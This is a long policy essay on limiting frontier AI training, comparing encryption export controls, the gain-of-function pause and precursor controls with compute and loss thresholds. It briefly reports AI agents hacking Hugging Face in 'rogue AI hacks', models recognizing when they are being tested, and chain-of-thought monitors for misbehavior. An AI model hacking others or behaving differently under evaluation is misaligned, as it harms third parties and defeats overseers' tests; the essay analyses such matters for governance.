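Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For decades after the Second World War it was almost entirely a military technology, and the US government classed it as a munition. Exporters needed a license for each sale of an encryption product. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) describes how these controls collapsed. Both Diffie and Landau favored looser rules. Whitfield Diffie co-invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key.

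After academics published public-key encryption methods in the 1970s, the US National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, sought legal control over encryption research and publication. It got only a voluntary arrangement in which researchers could send it their papers for an opinion. The government relied instead on export controls, which also weakened encryption at home. American computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad, and producing separate versions for the two markets was expensive, so many sold the weaker version allowed for export everywhere.

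In 1992 the government agreed to approve products more quickly if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a personal computer of the time could try them all in about a month. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long to break. The government raised the limit to 56 bits in 1998, but by then customers wanted 128-bit keys.

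By that time strong encryption was also freely available. The programmer Philip Zimmermann had written Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email program with keys far longer than the rules allowed. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year and then dropped the case. MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could scan easily, and the government did not try to stop it. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, won two court rulings that he had a free-speech right to publish encryption code online, although the appeals court later withdrew its opinion for a rehearing that never took place. Foreign programmers could also add encryption to any open-source program exported from the United States without it.

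Commercial pressure grew at the same time, because businesses needed encryption to trade over the internet and foreign companies were ready to supply it. On January 14, 2000, the government freed most retail encryption products from export licensing. People who published open-source encryption only had to notify the authorities.

Diffie and Landau judge that the export controls on encryption worked for forty of their fifty years. But for much of that time few civilians wanted encryption, so there was little demand for the controls to restrict. Vermeer thinks they probably limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption. Motivated users could still get it, and they may have been the people who worried the NSA most. The policy also caused lasting damage. Designers had built weak "export-grade" options into technical standards, and researchers were still finding security flaws linked to them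 in 2023.

Open-weight AI models spread as freely as PGP did, and American courts might protect their publication as speech. Vermeer warns policymakers against relying on control of software or model weights. The comparison is less useful for judging a restriction on training, because one programmer could write PGP on an ordinary computer, whereas training a frontier model takes a data center full of specialized chips. PGP also met its users' needs for years, while users of an open model depend on its developer for stronger models.

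### Gain-of-function virus research

In gain-of-function research, scientists alter a virus or another organism to give it new or stronger abilities, often to learn how it might evolve in nature. Two studies in 2011 produced bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* reports that this work led to a year-long moratorium on H5N1 bird flu research. In October 2014, after a series of safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government paused its funding for some experiments.

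The pause covered a narrow set of projects. It applied to experiments that might reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air in mammals, according to the Department of Health and Human Services guide *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014). Researchers could still monitor natural flu viruses, study isolated genes and run computer models. Agency heads could also grant exceptions for work urgent to public health or national security. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) first identified 18 projects that might have to pause, and Discover later put the number at 21.

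Within this group, the government halted work under federal contracts but only asked researchers with existing grants to pause voluntarily. The pause did not apply to work funded by private foundations, companies or foreign governments. HHS's guide gives no figures for that work, so the number of paused American projects is weak evidence of whether the worldwide total fell.

The government planned a 12-month review, but the pause lasted 38 months. According to NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017), it ended on December 19, 2017, when HHS issued a framework for deciding which of these experiments to fund. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reports that experts welcomed the framework but said it left important questions open, including how to publish risky findings responsibly. Despite the delay,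 the pause served its purpose of giving the government time to write rules.

An earlier pause in biology reached much further, although no government imposed it. In the 1970s, scientists who had learned to combine DNA from different organisms worried that modified microbes might cause cancer, and a committee of them called for a halt to some experiments. Researchers in universities and industry around the world complied. After a conference at Asilomar, California, in 1975, they resumed work under agreed restrictions. Vermeer attributes this success to a small community that shared an understanding of the risks and kept the discussion to technical safety. By 2018, the field had more researchers, more money and less agreement. That year, a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited babies despite official rules and public warnings. Other researchers had known about the project and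 did not stop it.

The gain-of-function pause resembles OpenAI's training halts of 2026, which also followed accidents and covered only part of the organization's work. But the US government pays for much of the country's academic biology, so it could stop virus experiments by withholding money. Private investors and customers pay for frontier AI, so a government that wanted to stop a training run would need a law or control over something else the developer needs.

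### Methamphetamine ingredients

In the 1990s, illegal laboratories made most American methamphetamine from one of two precursors, ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are also ingredients of cold medicines. Only a few companies carried out the complex industrial process needed to make them, so the precursors looked like a good chokepoint. In mid-1995 the US government disrupted their supply.

Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, compared the methamphetamine market before and after this crackdown. The price tripled and purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%, treatment admissions by 35%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest, as measured by drug tests, by 55%. Property and violent crime did not fall substantially. The study relied largely on changes over time, so something else that happened in 1995 could have affected the results,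 but few other causes would explain such a sudden change in the market.

The market recovered quickly, with the price back at its original level within four months and purity, hospital admissions and arrests nearly back at theirs within 18. If admissions fell by half at once and then rose steadily to their original level over 18 months, the crackdown prevented about as many admissions as would normally occur in four and a half months. *Does precursor regulation make a difference?* (Reuter and Caulkins, 2003) makes the same point about an earlier study of these controls: the total benefit depends on how long the effect lasts as well as on its peak.

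Reuter and Caulkins also found no increase in a national price series for 1995. A four-month spike is easier to miss in national averages, but the disagreement makes the price result less certain. Other figures suggest that methamphetamine use fell. In San Diego, the share of male arrestees testing positive for the drug fell from 41% in 1994 to 29% in 1996. Nationally, emergency department cases involving methamphetamine dropped by 31%, while those for other drugs rose by 6%.

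Dobkin and Nicosia called the crackdown possibly the Drug Enforcement Administration's greatest success in disrupting the supply of a major illegal drug. They credited "a highly concentrated input supply market" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The War on Drugs*, 2009). They doubted that the government could repeat this success with cocaine or heroin, whose suppliers are more scattered.

Later rules had less effect, according to *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013). A 1988 law had controlled the precursors as bulk powder but not as tablets. Congress restricted ephedrine tablets in 1993, and in 1996 it limited larger sales of products containing precursors but exempted blister packs. Each time, methamphetamine makers switched to products that were still unregulated, and eventually to ordinary cold medicine. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states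 restricted sales of those medicines. Because the states acted at different times, the paper could compare states that already had a law with those that did not. The laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36%, but consumption did not measurably change. Imports from Mexico had increased at about the same time.

Mexican producers also moved to a recipe that needs neither ephedrine nor pseudoephedrine. By 2010 this recipe accounted for most methamphetamine in the United States, according to *The influence of transformations in supply on methamphetamine initiation*, and the number of samples seized rose by 75% between 2014 and 2019. The controls had closed many small laboratories and left the market to larger foreign ones.

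AI developers might respond to a cap on training in similar ways, by finding methods that need less compute or by moving the work abroad. They would be easier to regulate than drug makers in one respect, because a frontier developer is a registered company with large premises, while a drug laboratory can fit in a kitchen. But drug makers use up their ingredients with every batch, so a cut in supply soon affects them, whereas chips last for years. If a government only stopped sales of new chips, developers could go on training with those they had. A restriction meant to work quickly would therefore have to cover the use of existing chips.

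### Conditions for a lasting restriction

These cases suggest that a restriction at one stage lasts longer when it controls a physical input with few suppliers and no good substitutes, when outsiders can observe the facilities, and when most of the relevant governments or researchers agree on the aim.

| Condition | Nuclear material | Encryption exports | Gain-of-function funding | Methamphetamine precursors | Large AI training runs |
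|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical input without substitutes | Yes | No | No, other funders could pay | Physical, but makers found substitutes | Chips, though better methods may reduce the number needed |
| Few suppliers | Yes | Not after programmers published code | One large funder in the United States, others elsewhere | Yes | Yes |
| Observable facilities | Declared sites, yes; inspectors missed several secret ones | No | Partly, through grant records | Precursor factories more than drug laboratories | The largest sites, but not what they compute |
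| Wide agreement | Yes, with a few important exceptions | No, by the 1990s | Partial | Limited across borders | Not yet |

Four cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, especially since only nuclear material meets nearly all of them. Fear of nuclear war may also have produced both the agreement and the willingness to pay for inspections. But the methamphetamine case shows that concentrated supply is not enough when producers can change the recipe.

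Vermeer reaches a similar conclusion by comparing AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He thinks nuclear-style governance could suit AI if AI poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that governments can control. If people can build dangerous models on general-purpose computers, he expects aggressive controls to do more harm than good, and prefers norms that researchers develop together, as genetic engineering researchers did at Asilomar. A restriction on training could therefore suit today's frontier models but become unworkable if training gets much cheaper.

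Vermeer also expected a moratorium on AI research to fail without agreement on the risks, and cited the unsuccessful 2023 call for a pause. He acknowledged that a serious incident might change this. The incidents of 2026 have not yet led to an international limit on training.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is also an imperfect precedent for such a limit because it let the five recognized nuclear powers keep their weapons. A worldwide cap on training would restrict the leaders in AI, which makes it more like the arms agreements between Washington and Moscow. In the first of those agreements, in the 1970s, the two sides relied on satellites and other intelligence because the Soviet Union feared that inspectors would spy. They accepted on-site inspections in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Twenty-six years after that treaty took effect, the United States accused Russia of secretly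 developing a banned missile, and later withdrew. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate, but it could not prevent the treaty from ending.

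## Whether the size of a training run still marks a dangerous model

A restriction on large training runs can postpone a dangerous ability only if developers need a large run to produce it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), splits this premise into two conditions. Training advanced models must require large clusters of chips that governments can monitor, and models that developers can train below the restriction's threshold must not be dangerous. Both conditions get harder to meet as training methods improve.

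### Why compute predicted capability

For a given training method, a model's pre-training loss *L* falls with training compute *C* roughly as a power law, *L* = *a* / *C*^*b*. Researchers estimate the constants *a* and *b* from smaller runs. If *b* is 0.05, for example, ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much. Large improvements therefore required a large cluster.

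Differences in compute also used to be much larger than differences in skill. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the compute used to train frontier models doubled about every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. An official who knew only the size of each training run could make a fair guess at which models deserved attention.

The power law holds only while the method stays the same. With better algorithms or cleaner data, a developer gets a lower loss from the same number of operations. Researchers measure such gains in effective compute, the amount of compute an older method would have needed for the same result. A run of 10^25 FLOP with methods ten times as efficient has an effective compute of 10^26 FLOP, but under a statute that counts operations, it is still a run of 10^25 FLOP.

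Specialized models further weaken the link between training compute and danger. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which special datasets improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would have. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, allowed for this by setting a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, compared with 10^26 for most models.

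Small general models can also match larger ones on some tests. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters performed about as well as o3-mini, a larger OpenAI reasoning model, when it used a technique that combines many attempts at an answer. This is limited evidence that small models can be as dangerous as larger ones, because a model can match another on short test questions and still be much worse at a long cyberattack.

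Developers can also download an open model and train it further, which may take a tiny fraction of the original compute. The resulting model gets most of its ability from the original run, so a threshold that counts only the new operations would miss it. If the law counts the original run as well, thousands of hobbyists with a copy of a large model could become regulated developers. As a compromise, an earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed, covered fine-tuned versions of a regulated model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

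### Hooker's objection and the first-filter reply

The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the best-known case against these rules in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold will probably miss the risks it was meant to catch. Small new models were already outperforming much larger old ones. If governments used compute at all, she wanted thresholds that change over time, alongside other measures of risk.

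Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* points out that a fixed threshold for training-run size will miss efficient new models while still flagging older, inefficient ones that are no more capable.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds the same year, in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They agree that compute is a crude proxy for risk and should not determine which safety measures a developer must take. They would use it as a first filter to pick out a few models for regulators to examine by other means. European law works partly this way, since a developer whose model is above the threshold can contest the presumption that the model is risky.

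This answers the complaint that compute does not measure danger, because a filter that only selects models for further examination need not be precise. A harmless model that is flagged takes up some of the developer's time with tests and paperwork, but a dangerous model that is missed may never be examined. The threshold therefore has to be low enough to catch dangerous models, and Hooker's point about change over time still applies, because a threshold that was low enough in 2023 may be too high by 2027. The same defense does not work for a pause or a cap, where the threshold alone decides what a developer may train and no further examination follows.

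### How fast a threshold ages

Suppose a dangerous ability at first requires a training run of 10^26 FLOP, and better methods divide the compute needed by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years, it requires 10^26 / *g*^*t* FLOP. If *g* is 3, a developer needs about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP after three years. If *g* is 6, the developer needs about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half a percent of the original amount.

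Published estimates of *g* range from under 2 to about 60. Reason Foundation uses an old rule of thumb that efficiency doubles every 16 months, which means it grows by a factor of 1.68 each year. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) studied models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pre-training compute needed for a given level of ability fell about threefold each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), also led by Ho, puts models and tests on a single scale, so researchers can compare models that have no tests in common. Its estimate of *g* is about 6.

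The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of ability, the analyst took the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to the decline in compute. The median line gives a 16-fold improvement each year, and an average weighted toward the levels the analyst considered most informative gives about 60-fold. The analyst expected a 20-fold improvement the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would lie between 2 and 200.

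The table applies these rates to the example. Its third column uses the 10^24 FLOP limit from Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. The last column is for the largest cluster that could go unregistered under that treaty, 16 H100s, which could perform about 2 × 10^23 operations in a year.

| Yearly improvement *g* | Compute needed after three years (FLOP) | Years until the run fits under a 10^24 cap | Years until an unregistered cluster could do it within a year |
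|---|---|---|---|
| 1.68 (Reason Foundation) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 8.9 | 12 |
| 3 (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| 6 (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | 4.6 × 10^23 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 16 (MIRI, median) | 2.4 × 10^22 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 60 (MIRI, weighted average) | 4.6 × 10^20 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

Much of the disagreement is about what to measure. The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, while MIRI's includes post-training. MIRI also measures catch-up progress, meaning how quickly others can match an existing model's level of ability. A government needs a measure of catch-up progress to judge how long a cap will hold, because that depends on when a second developer could repeat a dangerous run with less compute.

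In a discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that the result depends heavily on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. Their developers had apparently used huge amounts of compute to make up for weaker methods, so almost any competent successor would look like a great advance. The reader expected that excluding the two models would give a rate close to earlier estimates, but granted that successors to such inefficient models really do need far less compute. If the first dangerous model is also inefficient, the compute needed to match it could drop sharply in the first year and more slowly afterwards.

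### Whether the rate is constant

The formula assumes that *g* is the same every year and for runs of every size. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested the second assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues implies that algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed the main innovations of that period from small models, one at a time, and could account for less than a tenfold gain.

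They found most of the missing gain by training models of different sizes. The Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM in 2017 and 2018, and its advantage grows with the size of the training run. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which draws on this work, adds another large one-time improvement, which came in 2022 when developers corrected a mistake in how they scaled up models. Progress of this kind comes in jumps, and much of it helps large developers more than small ones.

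In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) illustrates the effect with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, might be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary model at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. If the gain rose evenly between those points on a log-log scale, the model would be about 2.4 times as efficient for a developer with 10^23 FLOP. Anyone who applied the fourfold figure to that developer would expect it to reach a dangerous ability sooner than it could.

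Over a year or two the error may be small. Davidson imagines a company that uses 10^25 FLOP to train its best model in 2025 and 3 × 10^25 in 2026. With its 2025 methods, it would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the new methods appear to be about three times as efficient. If the company tried the new methods at 10^25 FLOP, it might find them 2.5 times as efficient instead. Only the companies have the data to show whether real gains follow this pattern, and Davidson asks them to publish it.

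So small developers may catch up more slowly than the table suggests, but there are also signs that progress has sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's pre-training loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Both larger runs and better methods lower the loss, so *g* can't be inferred from this figure, but it makes a steady rate hard to assume. The rate could rise again if AI systems do more of the research. The dates in the table are best read as a range of possibilities, and a lawmaker who treats any one of them as a forecast is taking a considerable risk.

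### Anthropic's disclosure

Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP is direct evidence that this number no longer reliably marks the frontier. Some of those models set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), which cites Kaplan's article. The figure covers both pre-training and post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong (backslashN, 2026). Anthropic had expected otherwise, stating that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger (Willison, 2025).

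According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks rapid progress in algorithms might let a developer stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one run, even if nothing limited the speed of its internal research. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A company could therefore spend billions of dollars on chips without any single run crossing the legal threshold.

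Anthropic had a policy reason to publish this disclosure. Since June 2026 it has asked lawmakers to lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP, and the disclosure supports that request. A lower threshold would bring more of Anthropic's own models under the law, but also models from smaller competitors.

Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, argues that the word "most" in the statement allows for Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 FLOP. He guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26. Some indirect evidence also points to large runs. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that Mythos costs about five times as much, which suggests a model about five times larger. *My picture of the present in AI* says Mythos is plausibly one of the first models big enough to make full use of 10^27 FLOP. None of these figures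 comes from Anthropic.

If Nesov is right, compute still separated the strongest Claude models from the others in 2026, though by a thin margin. He also estimates that methods introduced since Fable 5's pre-training are about three times as efficient, so Anthropic could now make an equally capable model with roughly 10^26 FLOP.

The disclosure affects laws and treaties differently. California's SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above its threshold, according to the National Law Review. One large run is therefore enough to make Anthropic a regulated developer, even if most of its models are smaller. But if Kaplan's prediction comes true, a leading company could stay outside the law no matter how much it earned. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold.

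A law must also do more than cover the right company. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, California said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident. A lower compute threshold would not by itself have made the attack reportable.

The worry for treaties is secret projects. backslashN gives the example of Plan A, which proposes that countries share algorithmic advances openly, because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models take less compute than Plan A's designers assumed, smaller hidden clusters become dangerous sooner. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities need. The treaty by Scher and colleagues has more room for error, since its cap is a hundred times lower than 10^26.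 Nothing in Anthropic's disclosure shows that a model like Fable fits under that cap today, but at a sixfold yearly improvement, the margin would last about two and a half years.

### Recognizing a large run

A threshold also fails if overseers cannot tell how much compute a developer used. European regulators rely on figures that developers report, as US officials did under the revoked executive order. Ansari found that no government has an independent technical way to check these figures. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, but those records do not cover developers with their own data centers, and a customer can divide its work among several providers.

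Software can often recognize AI training from patterns in power use, network traffic and chip activity. In one set of tests where nobody was trying to hide anything, it identified training correctly 95% of the time across ten model designs. Researchers have not systematically tested the software against developers who disguise their work, and it is less accurate when training is spread over several providers. Electricity use alone is less informative, since a climate simulation can draw as much power as a training run.

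Chips that count their own operations would give inspectors better evidence. Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but engineers built them for debugging, and someone with access to the chip's built-in software can reach them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, or five and a half to eight years in total. At a threefold yearly improvement, the run of 10^26 FLOP in the earlier example would shrink to about 2.4 × 10^23 after five and a half years and 1.5 × 10^22 after eight. Governments would then need the meters to find runs hundreds or thousands of times smaller than those that worry them now.

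Developers might also train one model across many small clusters, each below the size that governments monitor. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, registering smaller ones, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers. These measures would make monitoring more intrusive, and a skilled adversary might evade the internet providers' checks. He also thinks governments would have to restrict some AI research to hold back development for more than a few months.

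### Replacements for a fixed threshold

Lawmakers could lower the threshold every year, test what models can do, or regulate whole companies. Under the law quoted in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, state officials who recommend changes to the definition must consider whether developers can tell before training that the rules apply to them, whether the definition is simple, and whether outsiders can check it.

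A falling threshold keeps the simplicity of a single number, but someone must choose how fast it falls. If lawmakers assume a threefold yearly improvement and the true rate is sixfold, the threshold will be eight times too high after three years. If they make the opposite mistake, it will be eight times too low and will burden many developers of harmless models. Even a correct schedule covers more developers each year, because many more companies can afford a run of 10^25 FLOP than one of 10^26.

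People disagree about whether the compute threshold should rise or fall. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the European threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, while Anthropic wants American lawmakers to lower theirs from 10^26 to 10^25. Both changes can make sense because they serve different aims. A threshold meant to cover only the leading developers has to rise as their training runs grow, while one meant to catch every model with a given dangerous ability has to fall as better methods produce that ability with less compute.

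Legislatures may be too slow to do either. Reason Foundation doubts that annual recommendations will persuade California's lawmakers to update the law each time. The vetoed bill would have let a state agency set the threshold from 2027, which would have been quicker but would have given officials more discretion over which companies to regulate.

Capability tests measure the danger itself, so they do not become outdated when training gets cheaper. They are also harder to game than they may appear. According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues that a company could make itself look weaker on broad capability tests only by making a worse product or lying about its results.

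Thorough tests are expensive, however. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in March 2026 that modest limits on computing power during tests made models seem less capable at cyberattacks than they were. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that higher limits change both the measured ability and how fast the frontier appears to move. Testers must therefore pay for long runs or risk declaring a dangerous model safe. Models may also recognize that they are being tested. Of four Claude models that Anthropic compared, Fable 5.2 scored highest for this awareness.

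Timing is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to prevent a dangerous model. A full test is possible only once the model exists, and by then somebody could steal it or use it internally. Barnett notes that the weights of the leading open models take up around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A developer that deleted a dangerous model might still be unable to prove to other countries that no copy remained.

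A company-level threshold would cover everything a large developer does, including small runs and internal use. Revenue and spending on chips appear in company accounts, so outsiders can check them more easily than the number of operations in one training run. But this approach can miss a small company with unusually efficient methods, a new company with no revenue, or a government laboratory. It may also burden a large company whose models are harmless. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* mentions the concern that a threshold creates a "regulatory cliff," which gives companies a reason to stay just below it. This concern applies to both revenue and compute thresholds.

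A test based on the cost of each run would be less useful, because better methods reduce cost as well as compute. Under the vetoed bill, a regulated model also had to cost more than $100 million to train, by the developer's own estimate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, so the bill would not have covered it.

| Trigger | Known before training? | Can outsiders check it? | What it is likely to miss | Main cost |
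|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute threshold | Yes | Partly, through chip records | Efficient new models | Protection weakens each year |
| Falling compute threshold | Yes, if the schedule is public | Partly, and less well for small runs | Dangerous models, if it falls too slowly | More developers to regulate each year |
| Capability tests | No | Yes, with access to the model | Abilities that testers fail to bring out | Expensive tests, after the model exists |
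| Company revenue or spending | Yes | Yes, from audited accounts | Small, new or state-run developers | Duties for large companies with harmless models |

Officials can combine these triggers when the aim is oversight. They could use company size to decide whom to watch, tests to decide which models need stronger safeguards, and a low compute threshold to find developers that are not yet large. Kaplan proposes such a mixture, with independent evaluators who work inside the companies and have access similar to employees'.

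A cap is harder to fix, since it must stop a run before anyone can test the resulting model. One alternative is to limit the total compute a company spends on making AI more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log all their computing work and let auditors check the records. In their example, research on capabilities falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%. They think strong audits could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. Splitting one large run into several small ones would then not help a company evade the limit. But the auditors would need records of almost everything the company computes, and someone would have to decide which research counts as making AI more capable.

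## Whether developers can make up the loss at other stages

Slowing pre-training delays dangerous abilities only if developers cannot get the same progress elsewhere. They could train existing models with more reinforcement learning, use more inference on each task, or look for better algorithms. In late 2026 senior scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed in public about how much these methods can substitute for pre-training, and both companies published figures that AI developers normally keep secret.

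### A common limit on loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 22, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that developers should use pre-training loss to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. He proposed common limits, based on loss and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until researchers could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. As an example of a suitable milestone, he gave a successor to chain-of-thought monitors (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). These monitors, usually separate models, check the reasoning that a model writes out as it works for signs of misbehavior. After reaching one milestone, developers would agree on the next limit.

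Unlike a limit on compute, a limit on loss does not loosen as training becomes more efficient. A developer with a better algorithm reaches the limit with fewer operations but must still stop there. Developers can also measure loss throughout a run, so they know when to stop. According to 机器之心, Pachocki also likes loss because one number reflects many abilities, it does not saturate as benchmarks do, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

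OpenAI measures loss on its internal source code, which gives low values because code is predictable. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) and overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761, and an unreleased model from November reached 0.732. Pachocki says that a model at about 0.76, only 0.15 below GPT-4, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be.

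Companies would first have to measure loss the same way, because loss per token depends on how they split text into tokens. Suppose two equally good models give the same sentence a probability of *e*^−20. If one company splits the sentence into 10 tokens and the other into 16, their models have losses of 2.0 and 1.25 per token, so the second looks much better. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit on loss per token would stop Anthropic sooner. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this is not hard, and they are probably right, since an auditor can divide the total loss by the number of characters instead.

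The companies would also need to use the same test text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think an independent body could make a shared dataset fairly easily (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). All three write for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development.

### How fast loss is falling

Cotra and Denain, who wrote METR's analysis with Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's released models, with a break in February 2026. Before the break, loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year. That is roughly a sevenfold acceleration, and 机器之心 gives METR's range as four to ten times.

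At the new rate, OpenAI's released models would go from 0.761 to 0.70 in a little under five months and reach 0.68 in a little over six, which means April or May 2027. At the old rate, this would have taken about three to four years. If companies spent a year negotiating a limit, they might not finish until after they had trained the models they wanted to hold back.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it has little test data. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, but that was two years too early to explain a break in 2026.

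Anthropic's figures suggest a real but smaller acceleration. On the company's scale, its loss fell by 0.034 in the 23 months to February 2025 and by 0.025 in the seven months from April to November 2026, so the monthly rate of decline was about 2.4 times as high in the later period.

Test scores have not accelerated as much. METR compared OpenAI's loss with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and found no matching change. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a possible explanation that METR published in a note on December 5. Models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so two with the same loss may gain different amounts from longer reasoning. METR presents this as a hypothesis and says it reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports.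 If the hypothesis is right, a fixed limit on loss could allow models with quite different abilities.

### What a limit would have stopped

Kaplan replied on December 4 that loss is an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training, but that it makes a poor limit because it ignores reinforcement learning. His main evidence is a comparison of OpenAI's losses with the models' scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. The table also shows what a limit of 0.90 would have meant for each model.

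| Model | Pre-training loss | Score on Anthropic's index | Under a limit of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | Allowed |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Allowed |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Forbidden |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 | Forbidden |

The limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason through problems step by step, using large amounts of reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 to this training.

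Anthropic had a similar experience. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 on its scale but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 respectively, so a limit on loss would have allowed all three or none.

These examples come mostly from 2024 and early 2025, when OpenAI's pre-training was changing little. Mowshowitz sees little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training. Pre-training began to improve again with GPT-5.3. If OpenAI had adopted a limit of 0.80 in 2023, it could still have released all of its pre-2026 models, but it could not have made GPT-6.2 Astra in its present form. Kaplan's comparison does not show how close OpenAI could have come to that model by doing more reinforcement learning on an older base model.

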